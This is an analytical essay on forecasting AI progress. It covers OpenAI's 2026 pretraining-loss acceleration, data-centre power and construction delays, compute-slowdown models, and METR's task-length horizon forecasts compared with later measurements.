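AI systems may also have sped up the research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that additional labour from AI has already made AI research about twice as fast, and that a shortage of computing for experiments has not cancelled the benefit. Doubling the speed of research could at most double the growth of algorithmic efficiency, whereas the observed change in slope was sevenfold. The timing is also a problem for this explanation, because if Spud contained two years of research, much of that work dated from 2024 and early 2025, when AI agents were considerably weaker.

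AI assistance could matter more in the future. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he did not think it had already happened. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that much past progress in data came from the kind of trial and error that automated researchers could do. But Davidson warns that if the best algorithms work only at larger scales, research would slow unless training runs kept growing.

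A change in training data could have lowered the loss quickly without making the model better at everything. OpenAI's test text is code, so a developer who put more code into the training mix would expect a lower loss, perhaps with worse results on other subjects. Raschka mentions the share of code as an example of an unglamorous choice that still produces gains. OpenAI has not published the composition of its training data, so there is little direct evidence for or against this explanation. If losses on prose or scientific papers fell equally fast after February 2026, a shift towards code would be an unlikely cause.

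### Could the break be a measurement artefact?

Loss per token depends on how a model's tokenizer divides text. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz relays a concern that the published series may not correct for the change. Suppose a model has a total loss of 910 on a text that the old tokenizer divides into 1,000 tokens, which is 0.91 per token. If the new tokenizer divides the same text into 950 tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well has a loss of 0.96 per token.

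An uncorrected change like this would have hidden about 0.05 of progress between 2023 and 2025. The true rate before the break would then be nearly 0.04 a year, and the acceleration would be about fourfold. The switch can't explain why loss fell so quickly in 2026, since it happened almost two years earlier. A tokenizer change could explain that drop only if OpenAI had switched again, this time to a tokenizer that uses more tokens for the same code.

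OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Sampling error would tend to scatter the models around the trend, and it partly cancels in comparisons because every model is tested on the same text. For example, if two models' losses on individual tokens differ with a standard deviation of 1, then 10,000 independent tokens measure the average difference to within about 0.01, which is small compared with a fall of 0.12. Tokens from the same file are not independent, so the real uncertainty would be larger, but it would have to be many times larger for chance to produce several improvements in a row.

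A small sample from one company's code may still be unrepresentative, and more tokens from the same source would not fix that. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

There is also a statistical reason to distrust the exact ratio of 7.1. Cotra and Denain located the break using the same 12 models they used to measure the slopes. A line with a movable bend will fit almost any irregular series better than a straight line, and will tend to put the bend where the contrast is greatest. Even so, loss fell by much more in 2026 than in the previous two years.

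### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December 2026, helps to separate causes specific to OpenAI from industry-wide ones. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. They think this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The companies used different test texts, so neither the levels nor the slopes are directly comparable.

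This is roughly what we would expect if OpenAI had been catching up. A developer that had not paused pretraining would have no backlog to release, so its progress would accelerate less. Anthropic's smaller acceleration, if it is real, needs another cause, such as newer chips or help from AI in research. That cause probably helped OpenAI too.

The explanations lead to very different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the rate since February 2026, about a year at the average rate since GPT-3.5, and almost three years at the 2022–2025 rate. The five-month estimate is too short if most of the recent fall was a jump caused by delayed work, and the two longer estimates are too long if AI-assisted research has permanently raised the rate. The next few base models should help show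 which explanation is right, especially if OpenAI also publishes how much computing it used to train them.

### Why capability indices did not bend as sharply

METR expected a break in loss to appear in capability measures too, because better prediction probably reflects greater intelligence to some degree. Yet neither ECI nor METR's own Capability Index shows a break in early 2026. In a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, Megan Kinniment and colleagues at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens. A model that uses them well can plan, check its work and try again, so its scores can rise while its base model's loss hardly changes. ECI and METR's index capture this improvement because they let models use output tokens flexibly, whereas loss measures the prediction of text that others have written. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis,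 and its notes receive less review than its reports.

Slower gains from better use of tokens could offset faster gains from better prediction. Suppose an index rises 14 points in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, better prediction contributes 1 point and better use of tokens contributes 13. In 2026, each contributes 7, so the contribution from prediction has risen sevenfold while the index has grown at the same rate.

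The explanation therefore works only if progress in the use of tokens slowed at about the time pretraining sped up. The two changes could be connected, since both kinds of work compete for the same chips and researchers. OpenAI could have moved resources into reinforcement learning in 2024 and back towards pretraining in 2026. The errors in the two component curves would then be negatively correlated, and the index would be steadier than either curve.

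There is some evidence that test conditions matter in this way. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models appeared. It found no acceleration on the fourth, which was based on WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly raised capabilities, including ECI scores, with almost no change in loss.

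A simpler possibility is that the measures follow different companies. The ECI frontier is the best score from any developer, so if OpenAI was only catching up in pretraining, its faster progress may not have sped up the frontier much. The full benefit of new base models may also take time to appear, because developers have to adapt their later training to them.

A forecaster who had the right loss curve would still have needed to know which abilities appear at which loss. OpenAI's mathematical results began at a loss of around 0.76, but people made that connection afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said that nobody had predicted where on that scale particular capabilities would appear.

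## Data centres and power: when infrastructure sets the pace

OpenAI's catch-up in pretraining probably depended on new data centres, which don't progress along a smooth curve. A chip that improves less than expected is still useful, but a data centre can't open until everything it needs is ready. Even if the building is finished and the chips and cooling are installed, it can't run without electricity.

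Power supply is setting the pace at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. Meta houses many of its chips there in weatherproof tents, and each group of tents has its own gas plant. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, twelve tents looked complete by the end of August 2026 but had no power. Epoch AI expects six of them to start operating around November and the other six, on a conservative estimate, in mid-2028.

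### Why the whole finishes later than its parts

Suppose a site needs four things. Each has an 80% chance of being ready on time and a 20% chance of being ten months late, and the delays are independent. The table gives invented dates in months from the start of the project.

| | On time (80%) | Late (20%) | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 16 | 26 | 18 |
| Chips | 18 | 28 | 20 |
| Building | 20 | 30 | 22 |
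| Power | 22 | 32 | 24 |

Power has the latest expected date, month 24. But there is a 0.8⁴, or 41%, chance that all four are on time and the site opens in month 22. The site has a 10% chance of opening in month 26, 13% in month 28, 16% in month 30 and 20% in month 32. The average opening date is month 26.5, two and a half months after the latest of the four expected dates. Anyone who plans around the latest of four suppliers' average dates will therefore be too optimistic, even if each supplier's estimate is unbiased.

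Correlation has the opposite effect here from the one it has when curves are multiplied. If a single shortage could delay either all four inputs or none, the site would open in month 32 or month 22, and the average would be month 24. Independent delays make the average opening later because any one of them can hold up the site.

### Cost and schedule overruns by type of project

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford, has collected records of about 16,000 projects in 136 countries, according to Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*. The table gives cost overruns from his 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, as reproduced in energyskeptic's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy*. The last two columns describe the tail, which Flyvbjerg defines as projects that cost at least 50% more than planned.

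| Project type | Mean overrun | Share in the tail | Mean overrun in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% | 204% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | 37% | 186% |
| IT | 73% | 18% | 447% |
| Fossil-fuel power | 16% | 14% | 109% |
| Wind power | 13% | 7% | 97% |
| Power transmission | 8% | 4% | 166% |
| Solar power | 1% | 2% | 50% |

Nuclear plants take 65% longer to build than planned. A separate study of energy projects found that nuclear carries the highest investment risk and solar the lowest (pv magazine, *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers*, 2025).

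Most nuclear plants run far over budget, whereas the typical IT project costs about what its planners expected, but a few cost many times more. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects, 4,677 of which had usable cost data. The median project cost exactly what was planned, but the mean was 1.8 times the estimate, and about one project in ten cost more than double. Beyond that point the data fit a power law with a tail exponent of about 1.3 (2.3 in the paper's convention), so overruns twice as large are only about 2.5 times rarer. With an exponent this low the variance is infinite, and a manager can't learn much about the worst case from the average of past projects.

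A power law in the cost ratio becomes an exponential tail in its logarithm, which is much heavier than the tail of a normal distribution but lighter than a power law in logs. The most extreme case was a small software customisation that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000, and nothing suggests that a $30 billion data centre could overrun by the same factor. However, the sample leaves out cancelled projects, many of which were probably going badly.

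Flyvbjerg and colleagues blame connections between components. In their simulation, a fault in one component forces changes in others, and occasionally the changes spread through the whole system. Solar farms avoid this because builders install the same panel thousands of times, and a fault in one barely affects the rest.

Data centres share features with all three. The buildings are repetitive, like a solar farm. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has eight, each with 103 megawatts (MW) for computing, and each can start work when it is finished. The equipment inside is more like an IT project. When Nvidia's GB200 chips needed a redesign, the developer Core Scientific had to redesign the infrastructure for them too. Power is the part most like a nuclear plant, because a large site may need a custom power plant, a pipeline and permits, and a problem with any of these can stop the whole project.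 The resemblance is only partial, because gas plants are a mature technology with a mean overrun of 16%.

The available figure for data centres falls between the extremes. Atif Ansar, an Oxford teaching fellow, says in Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* that nine out of ten are late and that the average delay is 34%. With that delay, a two-year project would take about 32 months. Ansar co-founded a company that helps builders forecast their schedules, so he has a commercial interest in the problem.

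### What the largest sites had running by late 2026

In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) named five American sites likely to pass one gigawatt (GW) of total power in 2026 and predicted the month for each. It based the dates on satellite images, permits and company statements. The table compares these dates with the power histories in Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Colossus 2*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, *Meta Prometheus* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The histories give IT power, which is the electricity for the computing equipment alone. Total power, which includes cooling, is usually 1.2 to 1.4 times as high.

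| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | January | March | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February | June | 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March, borderline | complete in June at 0.8–0.9 GW | never reached |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May | about 0.6 GW in November | over 6 months |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | July | about November | about 4 months |

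No site was early. For the three that reached a gigawatt, the remaining work took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as Epoch AI had expected, even though construction was already far along and visible from space.

The error in total capacity was smaller. The forecast implied that the five sites would have at least 5 GW by the end of July, but they had about 4.3 GW, a shortfall of roughly 15%. They passed 5 GW around the start of November. In natural logarithms, the July error is about 0.15, which is small compared with Cotra's error of 0.84 a year for algorithms.

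These outcomes are estimates too. Epoch AI inferred the opening date of Abilene's last two buildings from the pace of earlier ones. According to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It has also listed Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power, compared with 946 MW in the site's own history. Epoch AI's figures for the site's computing capacity range from 1.1 million to 1.5 million H100s, while the 2025 forecast was 1.4 million. Part of the shortfall at Prometheus arose because Epoch AI stopped counting six buildings in April that turned out not to be for AI, according to its *Changelog*.

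Company announcements were less accurate than Epoch AI's forecasts in one case and about as accurate in others. In January 2026 Elon Musk called Colossus 2 the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised 1.5 GW in April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI could find only 350 MW of cooling there. Epoch AI now expects the site to reach 1.5 GW in February 2027, ten months after Musk's date.

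Crusoe (2025), the developer of the Abilene site, planned to power up the first two buildings in the first half of 2025 and finish all eight by mid-2026. The first two began operating in September and December 2025. If the last two opened in November 2026 as estimated, the whole project took about 29 months instead of 24, around 20% longer than planned. Microsoft came closest to its planned date. Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin* gave early 2026 as the date for the first building of its Wisconsin site, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts the opening in April, though the company confirmed full operation only in June (Oladimeji, 2026).

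### Announced projects and real ones

Industry-wide estimates of delay vary widely, mostly because people count different projects. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports the data firm Sightline Climate's finding that up to half of the projects due in 2026 could be late. As much as 11 GW of that capacity showed no sign of construction, though building usually takes 12 to 18 months. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* counts 387 projects announced in 2024 that nobody has begun to build.

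Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reply that most of the missing capacity was never realistic. Developers often announce a site before they have finance, equipment or a grid connection. Knuhtsen and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts. Over six months, the firm's forecast of the capacity that large technology companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 moved by about 1%, and its forecast for leased sites by less than 5%.

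They are probably right that a forecaster should ignore most announcements. But a forecast that hardly changes can still be wrong, and only the year-end count can test it. The firm's own examples include serious delays. A developer in New Jersey planned to deliver its first 50 MW in four months and took ten or eleven. The walls went up quickly, but installing the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer.

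The worst example is an Oracle site in New Mexico that will serve OpenAI. It was originally due to start operating in late 2026. The developer could not get permits for its gas turbines in time, so Oracle switched to fuel cells, which also need gas. The only planned pipeline then ran into problems over state land and a missing historic-preservation approval. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. Switching to fuel cells saved no time because the pipeline had become the bottleneck.

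SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on weekly satellite monitoring of 138 American projects, finds that build times have fallen by five months for projects that break ground. A forecaster who relied on older build times would have been too pessimistic about these projects. The uncertainty is greatest before construction starts, when a project may be two years away or may never happen.

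### The record of training-compute forecasts

Forecasts of training compute have done well when they accounted for what developers could afford, and badly when they only extended the trend. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. Extending that trend from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from late 2017, gives a 550-fold increase by mid-2020, when GPT-3 appeared. By OpenAI's count, GPT-3 used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of nearly 300. Early training runs were so cheap that developers could multiply their budgets several times a year, which became much harder once a run cost millions of dollars.

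Cotra forecast chips and spending separately in 2020, and her figure for 2025 was only about 2.5 times too low. The split helped because she could reason about how much a company might spend, which a trend in total computing doesn't show.

Today's forecasts can also be checked against construction schedules. In late 2025, Epoch AI calculated that if trends continued, the largest training run in late 2027 would use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million by early 2027, and Microsoft's Wisconsin site should reach 4.5 million in May 2028. A run of the forecast size would need more than Colossus 2 can supply, so a developer might have to link several sites or wait a few months for a larger one.

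### What a slowdown in computing would do to capability

A late building reduces computing for a few months. A lasting fall in the growth of computing is a bigger problem, and Whitfill and colleagues model its effect on the task-length horizon (how long a task takes skilled people when AI completes it half the time). They assume that the horizon, Y, depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

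Here A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training computing. If F is a power law, this gives

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where growth means the yearly change in logarithms. The value of γ is how strongly the horizon responds to effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at 0.454, so doubling effective compute makes the horizon about 37% longer.

In the main model, computing is the only input to research, so A grows λ/β times as fast as experimental computing. If training and experimental computing grow at the same rate, the horizon grows γ(1 + λ/β) times as fast as computing, so halving the growth rate of computing also halves that of the horizon.

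Whitfill and colleagues tested whether F is a power law by comparing small and large models from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the training method is nearly the same at every size. A straight line on logarithmic scales fitted well, and a shared slope accounted for 95% of the variation after they adjusted for how much data each model had used. However, the horizon levelled off slightly at the top, and two families are not much evidence.

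One forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, under which its computing power follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. In this forecast, AI that can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

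The size of the delay depends heavily on what drives algorithmic progress. Suppose growth in computing halves today and a milestone would otherwise be four years away. When Whitfill and colleagues add researchers as a second input, the horizon's growth slows by about 45% instead of 50%. The last row of the table assumes, contrary to the main model, that algorithms keep improving at their old rate whatever happens to computing. It uses the paper's value of 0.95 for λ/β.

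| What drives algorithms | Growth of the horizon | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Computing only | 50% of the old rate | 8 years |
| Computing and researchers | 55% | 7.3 years |
| Neither | 74% | 5.4 years |

The delay therefore ranges from four years to less than a year and a half. It could be shorter still if AI systems speed up research on algorithms, as Davidson estimates they already have. But if the slight levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, each further gain needs more computing power, and the delay in reaching week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

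### How much delay developers can absorb

Most construction delays are short enough for developers to work around. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a four-month delay leaves a developer with a third less computing power than planned. With γ at 0.454, the horizon would be about 17% shorter. If the horizon also doubles every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025, the developer loses less than two months of progress. The loss approaches four months only if experiments are equally short of chips.

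Existing chips can fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) puts the world's AI computing at about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One unfinished building at Abilene would have added 0.6% to that. A developer that needs more chips for training can take them from experiments or from serving customers, though either would be a significant sacrifice.

Developers can also rent computing capacity. Anthropic has used part of Colossus 2, a competitor's site, since June 2026. When OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene, Microsoft took over the neighbouring 900 MW site. Such deals move capacity between companies without adding any, so they protect a single developer better than they protect the industry. They also make the best model across all companies easier to forecast than a particular company's best model, because scarce capacity can go to whoever will pay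 most.

Better algorithms keep capability rising during a delay in computing supply, but they don't necessarily recover the lost ground. If efficiency triples every year, four months of progress makes up for a 31% shortfall in computing, almost exactly the loss from a four-month delay. But those improvements would have come anyway, so researchers can make up for the delay only if the shortage leads them to find savings they would otherwise have missed.

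All three remedies work less well when every site is short of the same thing. At least three of the seven sites in Stargate, OpenAI's group of US data centres, are due to burn gas on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. This removes one delay but makes them compete for turbines and pipelines. Money could also run short everywhere at once. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* summarises a case study of Anthropic, which found that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It also summarises an analysis showing that, by the third quarter of 2026, five of the largest builders were on course to be spending more on capital projects than their operations bring in.

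A general chip shortage may not slow the largest training runs for several years, because their developers can take a larger share of the world's chips. In late 2025 the largest site held about 2% of the world's AI computing. If training runs keep growing 5× a year while the world's computing grows 2.5×, the share needed for the largest run would double every year and reach about a third by late 2029. A developer would then have to outbid almost everyone else for chips or let its training runs grow more slowly.

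## The task-length trend and the arrival of reasoning models

A forecaster who correctly predicts the growth of computing still has to predict what the resulting models can do. The best-known capability trend is METR's task-length horizon, which grew exponentially from 2019. In March 2025, METR published a forecast that extended this trend. By late 2026, the best models' horizons were more than six times as long as forecast.

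### How METR estimates the horizon

METR collects software tasks that a program can score automatically, such as writing a function or training a classifier. It times engineers on each task, usually over about four attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe what follows. Each AI model attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

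ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. These minutes measure how long the task takes people, regardless of how long the AI takes.

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp cutoff at its horizon. tdo (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply that GPT-5 would complete about 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon.

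METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of record-setting models' horizons against their release dates. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth.

### The March 2025 forecast

GPT-2 had a horizon of about two seconds in February 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 50 minutes six years later. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or one doubling about every seven months. METR predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

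The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon and doubles it every seven months. The measured values for 2025 include those tdo collected. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). For GPT-6 Astra, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a "work week", which we take as 40 hours.

| Model | Released | Forecast | Measured | Forecast too low by |
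|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 59 min | 1 h 32 min | 1.6× |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 2 h 17 min | 1.6× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 h 2 min | 4 h 49 min | 2.4× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 2.6 h | about 12 h | 4.7× |
| GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 6 h | about 40 h | 6.6× |

The last error is 1.89 in natural logarithms. The forecast implied sevenfold growth over 20 months, but the horizon grew 48-fold, doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal also gives 3.6 months as METR's latest estimate of the doubling time.

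Farmer and Lafond's formulas show roughly how surprising this is. For a quantity whose natural logarithm grows by 1.19 a year, they imply a volatility of 0.57 to 0.92. A 20-month forecast based on six yearly changes then has a typical error of 0.84 to 1.35. The actual horizon was therefore 1.4 to 2.3 typical errors from the forecast, which is a large miss but not an extraordinary one for a quantity that changes this fast.

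METR had noted in 2025 that the most recent models suggested a faster rate, perhaps a doubling every three to five months, though this was based on only six data points. Doubling every four months from the same start gives 27 hours for October 2026, which is too low by a factor of only 1.5. Evidence for a faster trend built up gradually. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 so far in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon would reach eight hours by then, so at that point the most aggressive forecasts had overestimated it by more than METR's had underestimated it.

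METR changed its set of tasks over time, which makes the later comparisons less exact. The first version had 170 tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists its results for models released up to November 2025. Most of those tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Version 1.1 has 228 tasks, including more long ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives results from another revision, which added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of the 6.6-fold error may therefore come from the new tasks, but the forecast was already too low by a factor of 2.4 for Opus 4.5, which METR measured on the original tasks.

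Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to adjust to a faster trend. On 14 January 2026 she predicted a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon was already half her median. In March she called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true year-end figure would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. If 40 hours is about right for late 2026, her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7 and her March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. A newer model could still prove the March guess right, but otherwise she will have overcorrected in response to a single very noisy measurement.

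### Testing for an acceleration

In an April 2026 test, Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had sped up: ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. It found no speed-up in the fourth, an index built from WeirdML.

An index such as ECI is needed because each benchmark measures ability only over a limited range. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, so their scores don't show which is better. ECI addresses this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. The scale has no natural unit, so it is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

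Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a straight line that may bend once, a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen over time. The most extreme of these, a hyperbola, reaches infinity on a finite date.

Flexible curves nearly always fit past data well, so Epoch AI compared curves by hindcasting. It fitted each curve to the data before a cutoff, measured the curve's error over the following six months, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the test. It also prepared the data in four ways, because companies have been releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress.

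On the three measures that sped up, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off gain and then improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. However, several steepening curves predicted nearly as well, and Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The test is of little help for forecasting five years ahead, because curves with similar errors at six months can give very different forecasts at five years.

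A single straight line best described progress on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent training has not focused on working with few attempts and no tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best, so progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

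The test shows how well someone could forecast after noticing the change, but not that anyone could have foreseen it. Epoch AI divided models into reasoning and non-reasoning because it already knew the distinction mattered, and before September 2024 there were no reasoning models to fit the second line to.

ECI scores give an idea of how far off earlier forecasts would have been. Someone who started from 130 in June 2024 and used the non-reasoning rate of 6 points a year would have predicted 137 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, and 144 for November 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The second error, 30 points, equals five years of progress at the old rate. A forecaster who started from GPT-5's score and used the reasoning-model rate of 14 points a year would have predicted 168 for November 2026, six points too low.

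Forecasting chips, spending and algorithms separately would not have prevented the first error, because a forecaster could have accounted for reasoning models only through a vague allowance for new ideas under algorithms.

METR estimated the task-length trend from six years of data, but reasoning models had existed for only the last six months, so the older data dominated the estimate. The long history therefore made the problem worse, although Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts of most technologies improve with more years of data.

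### Why a product of S-curves can look exponential

If reasoning was a separate source of progress, it could also run out. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit an approaching plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They modelled the horizon as

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base curve represents pretraining and other training apart from reasoning. The base and reasoning curves are both sigmoids, or S-curves, which grow exponentially at first, pass an inflection point halfway to their ceiling and then level off. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each curve contributes, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning.

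An invented example shows how the total can grow steadily while its parts do not:

| Year | Growth from the base model | Growth from reasoning | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0× | 1.0× | 3.0× |
| 2 | 2.5× | 1.2× | 3.0× |
| 3 | 1.5× | 2.0× | 3.0× |
| 4 | 1.2× | 2.5× | 3.0× |
| 5 | 1.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× |
| 6 | 1.0× | 1.5× | 1.5× |
| 7 | 1.0× | 1.1× | 1.1× |

The total triples every year for five years, with no sign of the coming slowdown. A forecaster who extends the trend for two more years predicts ninefold growth, but the actual growth is 1.65-fold. The forecaster could have seen the slowdown coming from the base model's curve, because by year 5 all the growth depended on reasoning.

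Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about the simpler case of k sigmoids multiplied together, with equal steepness and evenly spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point the product grows as e^(kx), where x is time. It then grows more slowly each time another component passes its inflection point, and after the last one it levels off. Between the first and last points, which are α apart, the product is roughly

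exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, which falls steadily to zero. A plain product of sigmoids therefore bends downward throughout on a logarithmic chart. It can look straight over a short period, but it can never accelerate. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can accelerate, because of the "1 +" in its formula. Reasoning barely affects the total while γ₂ × reasoning is far below 1, but it adds growth quickly once γ₂ × reasoning becomes large.

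They are right that a steady exponential trend can come from a series of components that each level off, and that such a trend lasts only as long as new components keep arriving. They interpret METR's forecast as depending on further breakthroughs. This is a good reason to look at the components even when the total has grown smoothly for years.

### How the fitted dates turned out

Ge and colleagues fitted their model to 15 record-setting AI models released up to November 2025. The fit put the base curve's inflection point at 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve's at 6 June 2026. Their projection stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then levelled off, while METR's kept rising. They also fitted a single sigmoid to the horizon as a whole, with an inflection point at 6 June 2025.

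The single sigmoid failed almost immediately. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The best horizon at that point, in June 2025, was roughly 100 minutes, so the ceiling was a little under three and a half hours. Opus 4.5 passed that ceiling within days of the last model in the data, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about 12 times as long.

The product model did better, but its projections were still far too low. In early July 2026, it was close to METR's seven-month trend, which gives a horizon of a little over four hours, whereas Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours five months earlier. By October, METR's projection had risen to six hours and the product model's was lower, while the measured horizon had risen to about 40 hours. There is no sign yet of the plateau. Fable 5.2 scored above the trend that Epoch AI had fitted to earlier reasoning models, and OpenAI's pretraining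 loss fell quickly in 2026, although the product model had predicted that base capabilities would flatten after 2024.

Ge and colleagues said they were offering an alternative hypothesis, not a rigorous forecast, and that new breakthroughs could keep growth going. Even so, their evidence was weak. They compared curves by squared error on the data used to fit them, and measured that error in units of time instead of logarithms. On that scale, a ten-minute error on GPT-5 counts as much as a ten-minute error on a model whose horizon is seconds long, so the few most recent models almost entirely determine the result. The single sigmoid had by far the smallest error on this test but made the worst forecast.

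Another, more general reason to distrust the timing is that, early on, a sigmoid with a high ceiling and a late inflection point looks almost identical to one with a low ceiling and an early inflection point. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only about a year. Data from the exponential phase therefore can't show whether the curve will level off at 10 hours or 100. The reasoning curve's inflection point was still in the future when Ge and colleagues estimated it, so its date depended heavily on the shape they assumed.

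### Accelerations that the frontier hides

The ECI frontier combines all developers, so it can look smoother than each developer's own record. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 break in the trend came from OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models. It soon overtook its rivals, so its trend became the frontier's. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Its earlier rate had been slightly higher than OpenAI's earlier rate, so after the doubling it progressed faster than OpenAI and caught up.

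An invented example shows how this works. Developer A speeds up from 6 to 14 points a year after year 1, and developer B from 7 to 16 after year 2:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 100 | 106 | 120 | 134 | 148 | 162 | 176 |
| Developer B | 101 | 108 | 115 | 131 | 147 | 163 | 179 |
| Frontier | 101 | 108 | 120 | 134 | 148 | 163 | 179 |
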